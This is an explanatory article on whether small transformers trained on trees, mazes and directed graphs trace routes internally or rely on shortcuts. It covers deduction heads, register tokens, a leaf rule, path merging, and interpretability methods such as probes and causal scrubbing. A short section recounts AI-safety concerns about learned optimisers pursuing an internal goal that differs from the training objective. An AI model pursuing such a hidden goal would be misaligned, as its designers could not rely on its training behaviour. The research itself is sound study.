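# Path-finding and maze-solving transformers: internal search or accumulated shortcuts

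## What would it mean for a path-finding transformer to search?

A path-finding transformer is a neural network, usually a small one, that takes a description of a graph or maze and outputs a route from a start to a goal. It has the same basic design as a large language model and produces the route one step at a time, much as a language model produces a sentence. Researchers train these models on solved examples, then examine their internals to work out how they find the routes. Route-finding suits this kind of study because computer scientists have long known several algorithms for it and what the intermediate steps of each look like, and they can check any answer by following the route.

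It is less clear which procedure a trained model runs. It may trace connections through the graph until it links the start to the goal, or it may rely on a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer on most training graphs without establishing which nodes connect to the goal. Either procedure can score close to 100 per cent on a test. Their results differ on graphs unlike the training graphs, though sometimes only inspecting the model's internals can distinguish them.

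### Graphs and mazes as text

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Edges can have a direction, and A→B is an edge from A to B. A tree is a graph without loops in which one node, the root, has no incoming edge and every other node has exactly one, from its parent. Nodes with no children are leaves. A maze is also a graph, with cells as nodes, open passages as edges, and walls as missing edges.

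A small tree might have the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F and F→H, with the root A as the start and H as the goal. A transformer works on sequences of tokens, so the tree has to be written as a list. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote each edge as a pair of tokens, shuffled the pairs so their order would not reveal the answer, and added the goal and the root at the end. In that format, the example might read F H, A C, B E, C F, A B, B D, followed by the goal H and the start A. The correct continuation is C, F, H.

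The forum post *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (2023), by tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, gives every cell of a maze its own token and lists the open passages as pairs of cells. Its sample maze has 36 cells and 35 passages and is a tree, so there is only one route between any two cells. The goal at (3,2) is five steps from the start at (0,0) if walls are ignored, but the route takes 23 steps. The path forks at (2,1). One branch goes to (3,1), which is next to the goal but separated from it by a wall, and reaches a dead end two cells later. The correct branch goes to (2,0), away from the goal, and 19 steps remain from there. A model that always moved towards the goal would fail here. The wall is also less obvious than it would be in a picture, because it is represented only by a pair missing from the list of passages.

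### Two ways to choose between B and C

In the small tree, the route has reached A and the model has to output B or C. Backward chaining starts at the goal, H, and repeatedly steps back along the edge into each node until it reaches A. The edge into H comes from F, the edge into F comes from C, and the edge into C comes from A, so the next node is C.

A rule that takes less computation is to avoid children that are dead ends. Brinkmann and colleagues found a rule of this sort in their tree model, as a fallback for goals too far away for backward chaining. It doesn't help on the example tree, where B leads to D and E, and C leads to F. Neither B nor C is a leaf, so a model using only this rule would have to choose between them at random. If we delete the edges B→D and B→E, B becomes a leaf and the rule picks C, as backward chaining does. We then couldn't tell from the output which of the two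 the model had used.

Some shortcuts give the right answer on the full tree by luck. The rule "take the child with the longest branch below it" gives C without using the goal, and it would do well on any training set whose goals tend to lie far from the start. Moving the goal from H to D exposes the shortcut, because backward chaining then gives B while the longest-branch rule still gives C. Changing the goal but no edges is one of the simplest tests available and needs no access to the model's internals, but it only catches shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

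### Inside a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running vector at each position as a residual stream, a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. In symbols, the vector at one position after layer ℓ is

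x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where a(ℓ) is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m(ℓ) that of its MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Since everything is a sum, researchers can split the final result into the contributions of individual parts.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each position it can draw on (in most of these models, the current one and those before it), then copies a weighted mix of what those positions hold. Elhage and colleagues stressed that where a head copies from and what it copies are computed separately. This is useful for graphs because, if a position holds both ends of an edge, a head can find that position by one end, F, and copy the other, C.

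After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In the simplest set-up, it picks the highest-scoring token as the next node. That whole computation is one forward pass. The model then appends the node to its input and runs again, so the route C, F, H takes three passes.

Within a pass, a step that depends on the result of an earlier step must happen in a later layer. The model cannot look up C from F until it has looked up F from H. A six-layer model that climbs one edge per layer can therefore climb at most six edges, however wide its layers are. Formally, transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, which are those that constant-depth circuits of threshold gates can solve. Under a standard conjecture, TC⁰ does not contain graph connectivity, the problem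 of deciding whether a path joins two nodes in a graph of any size.

The conjecture rules out a fixed-depth solution for graphs of every size, but a transformer of limited depth can still handle large graphs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that connectivity needs only a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Their construction needs 32 layers for graphs of up to 128 nodes and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. The depth stays low because the model joins stretches of path instead of adding one edge at a time. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, a theoretical paper from 2025, each attention layer triples the distance covered, so L layers reach 3^L steps and four layers reach 81. This is possible because a transformer need not pass messages along the graph's own edges; as *Transformers, parallel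 computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) pointed out, any position can draw on any other that the attention pattern allows. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) likewise found that extra layers exponentially increase the lookahead a model can handle, which is the number of steps it must trace before it can tell the right next node from the wrong ones.

Depth limits of this kind describe what a model could compute with some setting of its weights. Training may not find that setting, so a model with ample depth can still learn a shortcut.

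### Where the question came from

Interest in search inside networks came largely from AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) called a system an optimiser if it is "internally searching through a search space" for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. Under this definition, behaviour alone doesn't determine whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it was the designer who searched for a way to do that. A network that did search would have its own objective, which could differ from the one its designers used in training. In the paper's maze example, an agent that has only encountered red doors may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behaviour in training is consistent with both. In a maze with blue doors and some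 red objects, the two goals would lead it to different places.

*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) discussed how to look for search in a transformer. In May 2023, Tilmanr and colleagues proposed training small GPT-2-style models on shortest paths through mazes, because the structure of the problem and its solutions is familiar and the models need little compute. They counted a model as searching if it explicitly considers possible future steps when choosing the next one, rather than relying on heuristics such as memorised solutions to patterns that recur across mazes. They connected this work to learned optimisers partly because they hoped such systems could be controlled. If a model's search process represents the goal separately, then changing that representation should make the model head for a different goal.

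The post mostly lists guesses, published before the results so that readers could make their own predictions. Some are about how the models represent the maze. Attention heads might link cells that are adjacent on the grid, and another circuit might check which of these have an open passage between them. Other guesses are about how the models find a route. They might discard dead ends in early layers, follow several paths in parallel, or represent cells that the route will only reach later. To test generalisation, the team planned to use mazes of other sizes, mazes with loops and therefore more than one route, and mazes from generators other than the randomised depth-first search used for the training set. The team thought it fairly plausible that the models would learn no systematic search, and expected any search the models did learn to run on top of heuristics.

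*Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, a later project proposal from the same group, states the motivating belief that solving mazes robustly should require some kind of internal search. This is reasonable, but it depends entirely on the model being robust, which high accuracy on mazes from the training generator would not establish.

"Search" is hard to define. The post *searching for searching for search* sought a definition that would cover random generation of options, gradient descent and binary search, but the result was so broad that its author called it useless for identifying search in a network. The post also argued that a network can only approximate a search of unbounded length, using a series of heuristics, because a forward pass has a limited number of steps. It therefore placed search and heuristics on a continuum and recommended looking for component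 steps such as generating, eliminating or comparing options.

Whether backward chaining on a tree counts as search depends on the definition. Every node but the root has exactly one parent, so the chain H, F, C involves no alternatives and no scoring. Under the 2019 definition, that is hardly search. But unlike the dead-end rule, backward chaining follows the edges to find out which child of A leads to H. Here, "internal search" has a wider meaning that covers any traversal or comparison of possible routes inside the network before it outputs the next step. Traversal means computation that passes from node to neighbouring node along edges, in either direction.

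### Representing, traversing, generalising

Much of the disagreement about these models comes from conflating whether a model represents the graph, whether it traverses that representation, and whether its procedure works on any graph. People often cite evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

A model represents the graph if some internal state mirrors its edges. If that state also affects the output, it is a world model in the sense interpretability researchers usually intend. A model can have such a state and still use a very crude procedure, and it is not unusual for a model to represent a graph without traversing it. A model that applies the dead-end rule at A, for example, needs the children of B and C available somewhere, so it might represent all six edges correctly and still choose between B and C at random.

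Traversal may not generalise either, so a model can trace edges and still give wrong answers. If we add the edge E→F to the tree, F has two parents, and there are two routes from A to H, one of three edges through C and one of four through B. A circuit that steps from each node to its parent worked on the original tree, but here it retrieves both C and E and cannot compare the lengths of the two routes. The circuit also fails on a long chain, because it runs out of layers before it reaches the end.

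Generalisation is also easy to misread from behaviour alone. Test graphs that are new to the model usually come from the same generator as the training graphs, so a shortcut fitted to that generator passes the test. Failure can also mislead, because if each cell has its own token, a model trained only on five-by-five mazes has had no chance to learn the token for a cell in the seventh row. It may fail on a larger maze for that reason alone, whatever procedure it uses on the cells it has learned. Tilmanr and colleagues noted that their size test would need careful handling of tokens to be even plausible.

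All this assumes a graph in context, where each prompt lists the edges of a new graph. The other common setting is a graph in weights, where the model learns one fixed graph during training and the graph never appears in the prompt. If the example tree were the fixed graph, the prompt would contain only A and H, and the model would have to reconstruct the edges from the example paths in its training data. Traversal is much harder to establish in this setting because a network could easily store a table that answers every query without following an edge. The table would need only one next step for each of the 11 pairs of nodes with a route from one to the other. With a graph in context, memorised answers are of little use because the edges change with every prompt. With a graph in weights, "unseen" also means a new pair of start and goal on the same graph rather than a new graph, and results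 do not transfer between the two settings without argument.

### Tools for looking inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from one part of the network to predict some fact, such as whether the graph contains the edge C→F. If it succeeds, the information is present and easy to decode. However, later layers may not use that information, and a powerful enough probe can do part of the computation itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend comparing the probe with one trained on random labels; the gap in accuracy between them is the probe's selectivity. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both kinds of mismatch in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the object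 tokens, but altering those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little, yet altering the same tokens flipped the prediction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sensibly concludes that researchers should use probes to generate hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. For path-finding, a probe can provide evidence about what the network represents, but little about whether it traverses the graph.

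A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then inspect which inputs activate each direction and give it a label, such as "passage between these two cells". They do not have to decide in advance which facts to look for, so the labels can suggest a representation nobody had thought to probe for. These labels need further testing, because a good reconstruction does not show that the dictionary matches the model's own units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a synthetic test with known features, three of four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. On activations from real language models, baselines with some parts frozen at random values matched fully trained autoencoders on the usual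 benchmarks, including interpretability and causal editing.

Activation patching is a causal intervention that changes an internal activation to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. We run the model on the example tree with goal H, where the answer is C, and again with goal D, where the answer is B. We then copy one activation from the D run into the H run and measure how far the logit of C falls relative to the logit of B. A large shift proves that something at that position matters to the choice, but not what it is. The position might hold the goal, a node halfway along the route, or a signal on its way elsewhere. A null result is weak evidence too, because networks often carry the same information along several pathways. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit (a subset of interacting components) typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

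Causal scrubbing tests a full account of what the parts do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced it in 2022, and Barez and colleagues still list it as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit. Suppose the claim is that a certain head carries the parent of the goal. Then its output on the example tree should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree where the parent of the goal is F, whatever the other edges are. The researcher makes all the swaps that the claim permits and computes how much performance survives:

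recovered share = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where L is the loss, the measure of error, for the scrubbed model, for random guessing and for the intact model. The test can be sobering. Redwood Research tried the accepted explanation of a well-known copying circuit in a two-layer language model and recovered 35 per cent; several amendments later the figure was 86.

A high score is better evidence than a successful patch because the account must hold under many swaps at once, but it still depends on the data. Redwood Research acknowledged that the method can accept a false or incomplete hypothesis, and that it cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. If every training and test tree had its goal at the deepest leaf, the hypothesis that a head tracks the goal's parent would get the same score as the hypothesis that it tracks the deepest leaf's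 parent.

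## Does a transformer trained on trees work backwards from the goal?

The one tree-trained transformer that researchers have analysed in detail does work backwards from the goal when the goal is no more than five edges away. Brinkmann and colleagues applied probes, patching and causal scrubbing to this small model and found a circuit that moves up the tree from the goal towards the current node, one edge per layer. For more distant goals, the model also uses partial routes worked out elsewhere in the prompt and the dead-end rule, which does not depend on the goal.

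Each tree had 16 nodes, each with at most two children, and the goal was always a leaf. The model had 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the full correct path from root to goal on 99.7 per cent of 15,000 unseen trees. Memorising can't explain this, because there are more than 10¹⁷ such labelled trees.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, reran the experiment from the released code and found that that score was based on single tokens, which is more lenient than scoring whole paths. They also found that the program generating the trees left statistical regularities a model could exploit. After they fixed both problems, their model still got 99.9 per cent of whole paths right.

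### Climbing from H to A

The example tree has edges A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F and F→H, with start A and goal H. The model predicts the next node at the last position of the prompt, so the information it uses has to reach that position.

The head in the first layer does two preparatory jobs. For every edge, it copies the first node onto the position of the second, so the position of H in the pair F H now holds both F and H. It also copies the goal to the last position. The climb then takes one layer per edge:

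| Layer | What the attention head does | Chain at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | joins the two nodes of each edge; copies the goal | H |
| 2 | finds the edge ending at H, copies its first node | H, F |
| 3 | finds the edge ending at F, copies its first node | H, F, C |
| 4 | finds the edge ending at C, copies its first node | H, F, C, A |
| 5 and 6 | nothing left to climb | H, F, C, A |

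The chain has reached A, and the node just before it was C, so the correct output is C. The model then appends C to its input and starts again from H. This time the chain reaches the current node, C, after two climbs, and the output is F.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do the climbing deduction heads. They resemble induction heads, a well-known kind of head in language models, which continue a sequence by repeating what came next last time. After "A B … A", an induction head promotes B. A deduction head instead retrieves what came before, so after "A B … B" it retrieves A. Because the first layer is used for preparation, a model with L layers can climb at most L−1 edges this way, so this model can climb at most five.

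Probes confirm what the first layer does. The researchers trained them on 8,000 examples and tested them on 8,000 more, scoring them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections. The score for reading a whole edge at its second node's position rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. At the first node's position, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because a position receives no information from later tokens. The score for reading the goal at the last position rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

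The weights are consistent with the probe results. In layer 1, attention depends on position. The second node of each pair attends to the token just before it, and the positions after the goal attend to the goal. In layer 2, the weights match the node named at the last position with the edge that ends in that node. From layer 3 on, the MLPs make the weights intractable to interpret this way, and the evidence for the later deduction heads comes mostly from causal scrubbing.

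The hypothesis for that test was that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ−1 edges above the goal. On the example tree, the layer-3 head should write C, so the test allows its output to be replaced with the same head's output from any other tree where C is two edges above the goal. The researchers made such swaps for each head, and the model kept close to 100 per cent of its performance on paths of up to five edges. A shortcut based on the general shape of the tree is unlikely to explain this, since the swapped-in outputs came from trees of other shapes.

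### Goals more than five edges away

Suppose we add the edges H→J, J→K and K→M to the example tree and make M the goal. The root is now six edges from the goal, one more than the circuit can climb. Paths in the 16-node trees can be up to 15 edges long, so the model needed some way to handle paths longer than five edges.

Part of the model's solution is to climb the tree from several nodes at once. It uses some positions in the prompt as register tokens, a form of working memory. These are positions it doesn't otherwise need, either because they hold nothing useful, like the commas between edges, or because the first layer has already copied their information to a neighboring position, like the first node of each edge. The model copies a node into each register token, and the deduction heads climb from that node just as they climb from the goal at the last position.

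In the extended tree, the last position holds M, K, J and H by the end of layer 4. If a register started from H, it holds H, F, C and A by then. The two chains overlap at H, so joining them gives the full route from M up to A, and the next node is C. This is path merging on a small scale, with a few registers feeding one position. Other models merge paths at every node.

The registers that Brinkmann and colleagues describe come before the goal in the prompt, so their climbs cannot depend on it. The choice of starting node also depends little on the tree. Across 1,000 trees, the register at position 36 started from node 6 most of the time. It started from a different node when node 6 had not yet appeared in the prompt, or when node 6 was a leaf and so was never the first node of an edge. The first layer's weights explain much of this, because they pair particular positions with particular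 node names. As a result, only some trees will have a register in a useful place.

A probe on the registers after layer 4 recovered the expected partial routes with an F1 of 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers derived the expected routes from the model's own attention patterns, so the probe mainly confirms that a register stores what it attended to.

The patching experiment is more informative. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the registers' contents after layer 4 with those from another tree, then measured the change in the logits at forks, where more than one next step is possible. Over ten runs of 1,000 samples, the swap had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little at five, and a significant effect on longer ones. The effect appears where a five-edge limit predicts it, which is good evidence that the model relies on registers for long paths and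 hardly at all for short ones.

Patching doesn't show how the model joins the chains, though. Maltoni and Ferrara note that the original analysis did not identify the merging circuit, which they list as not yet fully understood. They point out that six layers would be more than enough if each one doubled the length of the known connections, since four doublings cover 16 edges. Nobody has shown that this model does that, and its few registers with their usual starting nodes look like a less systematic method.

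### A rule that ignores the goal

Causal scrubbing also showed that the last two layers behave differently on paths longer than five edges. On these paths, the deduction-head account still explained most of what the first four heads did, but it failed for layers 5 and 6. When the researchers swapped those heads' outputs on the assumption that they were still climbing the tree, the model made confident mistakes. These produce a higher loss than random guesses, so the recovered share can fall below zero.

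Some of what these two heads do on long paths is to read from the registers. They also implement the dead-end rule, or leaf rule, which favours children of the current node that are not leaves. From the last position, both heads attend to every edge in the list except those that leave the current node. This has three effects on the logits:

- each edge lowers the logit of its second node;
- each edge raises the logit of its first node;
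- each node already on the path lowers its own logit.

To see how this amounts to a leaf rule, delete B→D and B→E from the original example tree, which makes B a leaf. At A, the heads skip A→B and A→C and attend to C→F and F→H. If we count each effect as one unit, which is a simplification, the scores are:

| Node | Raised as first node | Lowered as second node | Lowered as part of the path | Total |
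|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| F | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

C ranks highest because it has a child of its own. Nodes elsewhere in the tree gain nothing overall, since the effects of being a parent and being a child roughly cancel out.

If the two deleted edges are restored, neither child is a leaf. On the same unit count, the rule would lean towards B, with a score of 2 against 1 for C, because two edges leave B. The calculation doesn't use the goal, so the scores are the same when the goal is D, for which B is the right choice, and when it is H, for which B is wrong.

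Probes place the rule late in the network. The F1 score for reading the current node's children at the last position was 0.00 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. The scores for reading which of those children are leaves were almost the same, at 0.00, 0.50 and 0.96.

This crude rule is useful because of how the researchers generated the trees. In a 16-node tree, a long path uses most of the nodes and leaves few for side branches. A path of 15 edges has no forks. A path of 14 edges leaves one node over, which must be a leaf attached to the path, so the leaf rule is right at any fork too far from the goal for backward chaining. With 13 edges, two nodes are left over, and the rule can fail only if they form a single two-node branch. High accuracy on the longest paths is therefore not evidence of long-range traversal.

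Medium-length paths are a harder test because they leave enough nodes off the path to form substantial wrong branches. Maltoni and Ferrara found that their model did worst on these paths early in training. Their explanation was similar: trees with medium-length paths tend to be more balanced, so they present more real choices.

### How much of the behaviour is traversal?

To check whether they had found everything that mattered, Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing test, but left unchanged whatever the heads in the last two layers read from the registers and from the second node of each edge. This recovered most of the model's performance on paths of all lengths, so backward chaining, registers and the leaf rule together seem to account for nearly everything the model does. But the researchers did not test the contributions they left unchanged, so the result doesn't show how much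 of the success on long paths comes from merged routes and how much from avoiding leaves.

The patching result only partly answers the question. Disturbing the registers makes the model's predictions worse on long paths, so the leaf rule does not fully explain those predictions. But Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that the predictions do not depend on the registers alone either.

The model can also use both procedures in one answer. On a ten-edge path, the goal is six to ten edges away during the first five moves, too far for a single climb, so the model needs a merged route or the leaf rule at any fork. From the sixth move on, the goal is within five edges and backward chaining is enough. Whether this model traverses the tree or uses a shortcut therefore depends on the remaining distance to the goal, and averaging over whole paths hides that difference.

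Several features of the experiment limit how far the finding generalizes. Only one path connects any two nodes in a tree, so the model never had to compare routes. All the trees were the same size, and the goal was always at the end of a branch.

The researchers also gave each node two tokens, one for when it comes first in an edge and one for when it comes second. This makes matching easier for a deduction head, because the token it has to match can only refer to the end of an edge. The separate tokens are not essential, since Maltoni and Ferrara's rerun reached 99.9 per cent with a single token per node. They reported that their experiments confirmed the original findings.

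The effect of edge order is less settled. The model trained on shuffled edge lists, but the analysis of its internals covers only lists ordered from the leaves to the root. A register can follow only edges that come before it in the prompt, so a different order changes which paths up the tree it can complete. According to preliminary observations by Brinkmann and colleagues, the model uses similar mechanisms for other orderings, but with different registers.

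What the model learns also depends on what it has to output. Maltoni and Ferrara removed one edge from each tree and trained the model to answer only whether the goal was still reachable from the root. A six-layer model could in principle answer this with the same backward climb. The model reached 80 to 90 per cent accuracy on the original trees, but this fell to between 50 and 60 per cent, not much better than guessing, when the researchers removed the regularities left by the generator.

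Their explanation is that a full path includes both easy and hard nodes to predict. Finding the last node before the goal takes only one climb up the tree, finding the one before that takes two, and so on. A yes-or-no answer has no such range of difficulty within a single example. After one pass through the training data, their model was much more accurate on nodes near the goal than on nodes far from it, and by the tenth pass the gap had largely closed. The explanation seems plausible, but it is an interpretation of the order in which the model learned to predict the nodes, and the researchers did not test it directly.

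### Writing the climb out

The model in these experiments needs several layers because it must climb from the goal to the root before it can output its first node. If it could output the path from the goal upwards, each step would need only one lookup. Maltoni and Ferrara tried this with a two-layer model that had no MLPs. It reached 99.7 per cent accuracy after two passes through the data when it went from leaf to root, but only 54 per cent after 50 passes when it went from root to leaf.

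Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* that training can find solutions of this kind. They studied two tasks, using one-layer transformers that write out their intermediate steps. In the backward task, the model writes the path from the goal to the root. In the forward task, it writes that path and then writes it again from root to goal.

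One attention head is enough for the backward task. Each column of the input holds an edge, with the parent in one slot and the child in another. At every step, the head compares the node it has just reached with all the child slots, and outputs the edge that matches. On the example tree it starts from H and writes F→H, then C→F, then A→C. In symbols, the output is

(X; Y) · softmax(Yᵀ B x),

where X holds the parents, Y the children, x is the node just reached, and B is the matrix that the model learns. The solution is a B that gives a node a score of α against itself and 0 against any other node. As α grows, attention concentrates on the right edge. The example input has eight columns (six edges, one for the root and one for the goal), so on the first step the right edge gets about 95 per cent of the attention if α is 5, and 99.97 per cent if α is 10. This is a deduction head, except that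 it makes its successive climbs in successive outputs instead of successive layers.

The forward task needs a second head, because the model has to turn round at the root. Every column now also carries a stage marker, which we can call "up" or "down". The edges in the prompt have the marker "down". The model's output for the example tree would be:

| Step | First head writes | Second head writes |
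|---|---|---|
| 1 | H, F | up |
| 2 | F, C | up |
| 3 | C, A | up |
| 4 | A, C | down |
| 5 | C, F | down |
| 6 | F, H | down |

The first head picks each move through the tree. It finds a pair whose second node is the current node and writes that pair in reverse. On the way up, it favours the edges in the prompt, so from F it finds the edge C→F and writes F, C. On the way down, it favours the pairs written during the climb, which are already reversed, so the same search leads from parent to child. From C it finds F, C and writes C, F. The model doesn't have to choose between the children of A, because C is the only one in the pairs written during the climb.

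The second head controls the stage, "up" or "down", by copying the marker from the highest-scoring column. A column gets one point for matching the current node and one for an empty parent slot. It also gains a smaller amount, c, if its marker agrees with the current stage, and loses c if it does not. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, c settles at about 1/4 during the climb. The root's column has an empty parent slot and the marker "down". When the model climbs to the root, A, that column scores 2 − c, or about 1.75, and the best "up" column scores 1 + c, or about 1.25, so the head copies "down" and the model starts to descend. At any other node on the climb, the root's column scores only 1 − c, or about 0.75, so the head copies "up". The switch works for any c between 0 and 1/2.

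Yang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, starting with all the trainable weights at zero, brings the training error as close to zero as desired in both tasks. The number of steps needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε for the backward task and 1/ε^1.5 for the forward one. The weights converge on the constructions just described, so training produces the division of labour between the two heads, although the researchers decided in advance that one head would output nodes and the other would output markers.

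They also proved that the trained model works on other trees. It was trained only on perfect binary trees, in which every node above the bottom level has exactly two children, but the guarantee covers any tree that uses the same set of node names. The guarantee weakens as the tree grows. For the backward task, doubling both the number of nodes and the path length raises the error bound about eightfold, so the model needs more training to be equally reliable. In experiments with up to 31 node names, the error also fell towards zero on 1,024 random trees of various depths, whose nodes had up to three children.

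The set-up makes the proofs much easier. The input presents each edge as a single unit, so the model does not have to learn the joining step that took up the whole first layer of the six-layer model. Many of the weights are fixed in advance, and the model sees the correct earlier steps during training. Unlike the six-layer model, this one follows one edge per forward pass and writes down the node it has reached, so hardly any of the traversal happens internally. The finding that carries over to the six-layer model is that gradient descent can learn a general rule for matching a node with the end of an edge.

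Recording the climb and reversing it works because there is only one way up a tree. On other graphs, a model may have to try a branch, fail and return. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) divides the heads of a two-layer model differently for this purpose. The first layer checks whether the current node has any unvisited neighbours. In the second layer, one head moves to the next unvisited neighbour, and the other returns to the parent if there is none. Exploring a whole tree of n nodes this way takes 2(n − 1) written steps. For the example tree, that is 12 steps, twice as many as recording the climb and reversing it.

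That is a construction, with no proof that training would arrive at it. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* does prove that training can produce a similar pair of competing heads, one for going forward and one for backtracking. Both heads are in the second layer and depend on a first layer that supplies each node's predecessor. The proof keeps the first layer fixed while the second learns, so it assumes this preparatory step, just as the work of Yang and colleagues starts with edges already joined.

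## Can a transformer search from every node at once?

Transformers can apparently search from every node at once on small graphs, although the evidence comes mainly from one set of experiments. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on graphs where a node can have several parents, so tracing back from the goal no longer follows a single chain. The models that learned the task seemed to keep a set of connected nodes for every node, and each layer enlarged these sets by joining them. But models learned this solution less often as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not help.

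### How far ahead the model has to look

Each prompt lists the edges of a directed acyclic graph, in which following the edges never leads back to an earlier node. The edges appear in random order, followed by a start and a goal. The model outputs only the next node on a path from the start to the goal. In the paper's example, the edges are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6, so the answer is 3. If several paths lead to the goal, a step along any of them counts as correct.

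Saparov and colleagues measured the difficulty of an example by its lookahead,

L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|),

where |P| is the number of edges on the path to the goal and the |Sᵢ| are the lengths of the other paths out of the start, those that share no later node with P. The formula takes the smaller number because a model can settle the choice either by reaching the goal or by ruling out every other branch. In the tree with edges A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F and F→H, the path from A to H has three edges, but the branch through B ends after two. The lookahead is therefore 2. Once D and E turn out to be dead ends, only C is left.

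Ordinary random graphs rarely require much lookahead. The paper's "naive" generator puts the nodes in a row, gives each one between one and four parents from the nodes to its left, and then picks a start and a goal at random. Among 10 million such graphs with 41 nodes, the lookahead was typically 1 or 2, larger values became exponentially rarer, and values above 6 almost never occurred. A large lookahead requires both a long path to the goal and a long wrong branch in the same graph, and random edges rarely produce both.

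### Training graphs with fewer shortcuts

The researchers therefore designed what they called the balanced distribution, in which every lookahead is equally common. To make a graph with lookahead L, the generator

- lays a chain of L edges from the start to the goal;
- attaches one or more wrong branches to the start, each L or L+1 edges long;
- often adds a chain that leads into the start;
- adds extra nodes with up to three parents and three children each, favouring connections to nodes that already have many;
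- shuffles the names of all the nodes.

Because the branches have nearly equal lengths, a rule such as "take the longest branch" is useless. The last three steps remove other clues. Without those steps, the start would be the only node with no incoming edge, and every other node would have exactly one. With 41 nodes, the largest possible lookahead is 20, because the start and two branches of 20 edges each use all the nodes.

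The main model followed the GPT-2 design, with six layers, one attention head per layer and a hidden dimension of 16. Unlike the tree model, it had no causal mask, so each position could attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Each version trained on 883 million examples that the generator produced during training. The table gives percentage accuracy on unseen graphs.

| Training graphs | Naive graphs | Lookahead 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
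|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The model trained on naive graphs does very well on new graphs from its own generator, but its accuracy drops sharply between lookaheads 4 and 5. Accuracy later recovers to about 50 per cent, but this doesn't show skill, because guessing also gets easier. Longer branches leave room for fewer of them, and at lookahead 20 there are only two to choose from, so a guess is right half the time.

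Balanced training fixes this, but only up to slightly beyond the range it covers. The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 scored 99 per cent at 13 and 96 per cent at 14, then fell to 84 per cent at 15 and to chance soon after. A model trained on star-shaped graphs, with separate chains leaving the start, scored at least 92 per cent at every balanced lookahead but only 65 per cent on naive graphs, so training on long searches alone is not enough either. Under the theory in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, the outcome also depends on the training graphs and on whether they lie within the model's capacity.

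### Joining paths instead of adding edges

Saparov and colleagues proposed that the successful models use path merging. In a chain of nine nodes, 1→2→…→9, the first layer connects the two ends of each edge, so each node's position holds its immediate neighbour. In each later layer, every position copies the set of nodes held by the furthest node it is already connected to. The table shows the furthest node connected to each of three positions.

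| After layer | Node 1 | Node 3 | Node 5 | Maximum reach in edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

In layer 4, node 1 already knows that it can reach 5. Node 5 has meanwhile worked out that it can reach 9, so one copy takes node 1 all the way to the end. In symbols, if R(v) is the set held at node v and u is a node at the edge of that set, then

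new R(v) = R(v) ∪ R(u).

Merging heads can reach up to 2^(ℓ−1) edges after ℓ layers. That is eight edges after four layers and 32 after six, compared with at most three and five for deduction heads. A merging head reaches further because it uses the longer stretches of path that other positions have just assembled. However, the model has to do this work at every node, including nodes on branches that turn out to be irrelevant.

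An attention head can find the right position to copy from either by matching a node name that appears in both sets or by using the order of the tokens to find a node one step beyond its own set.

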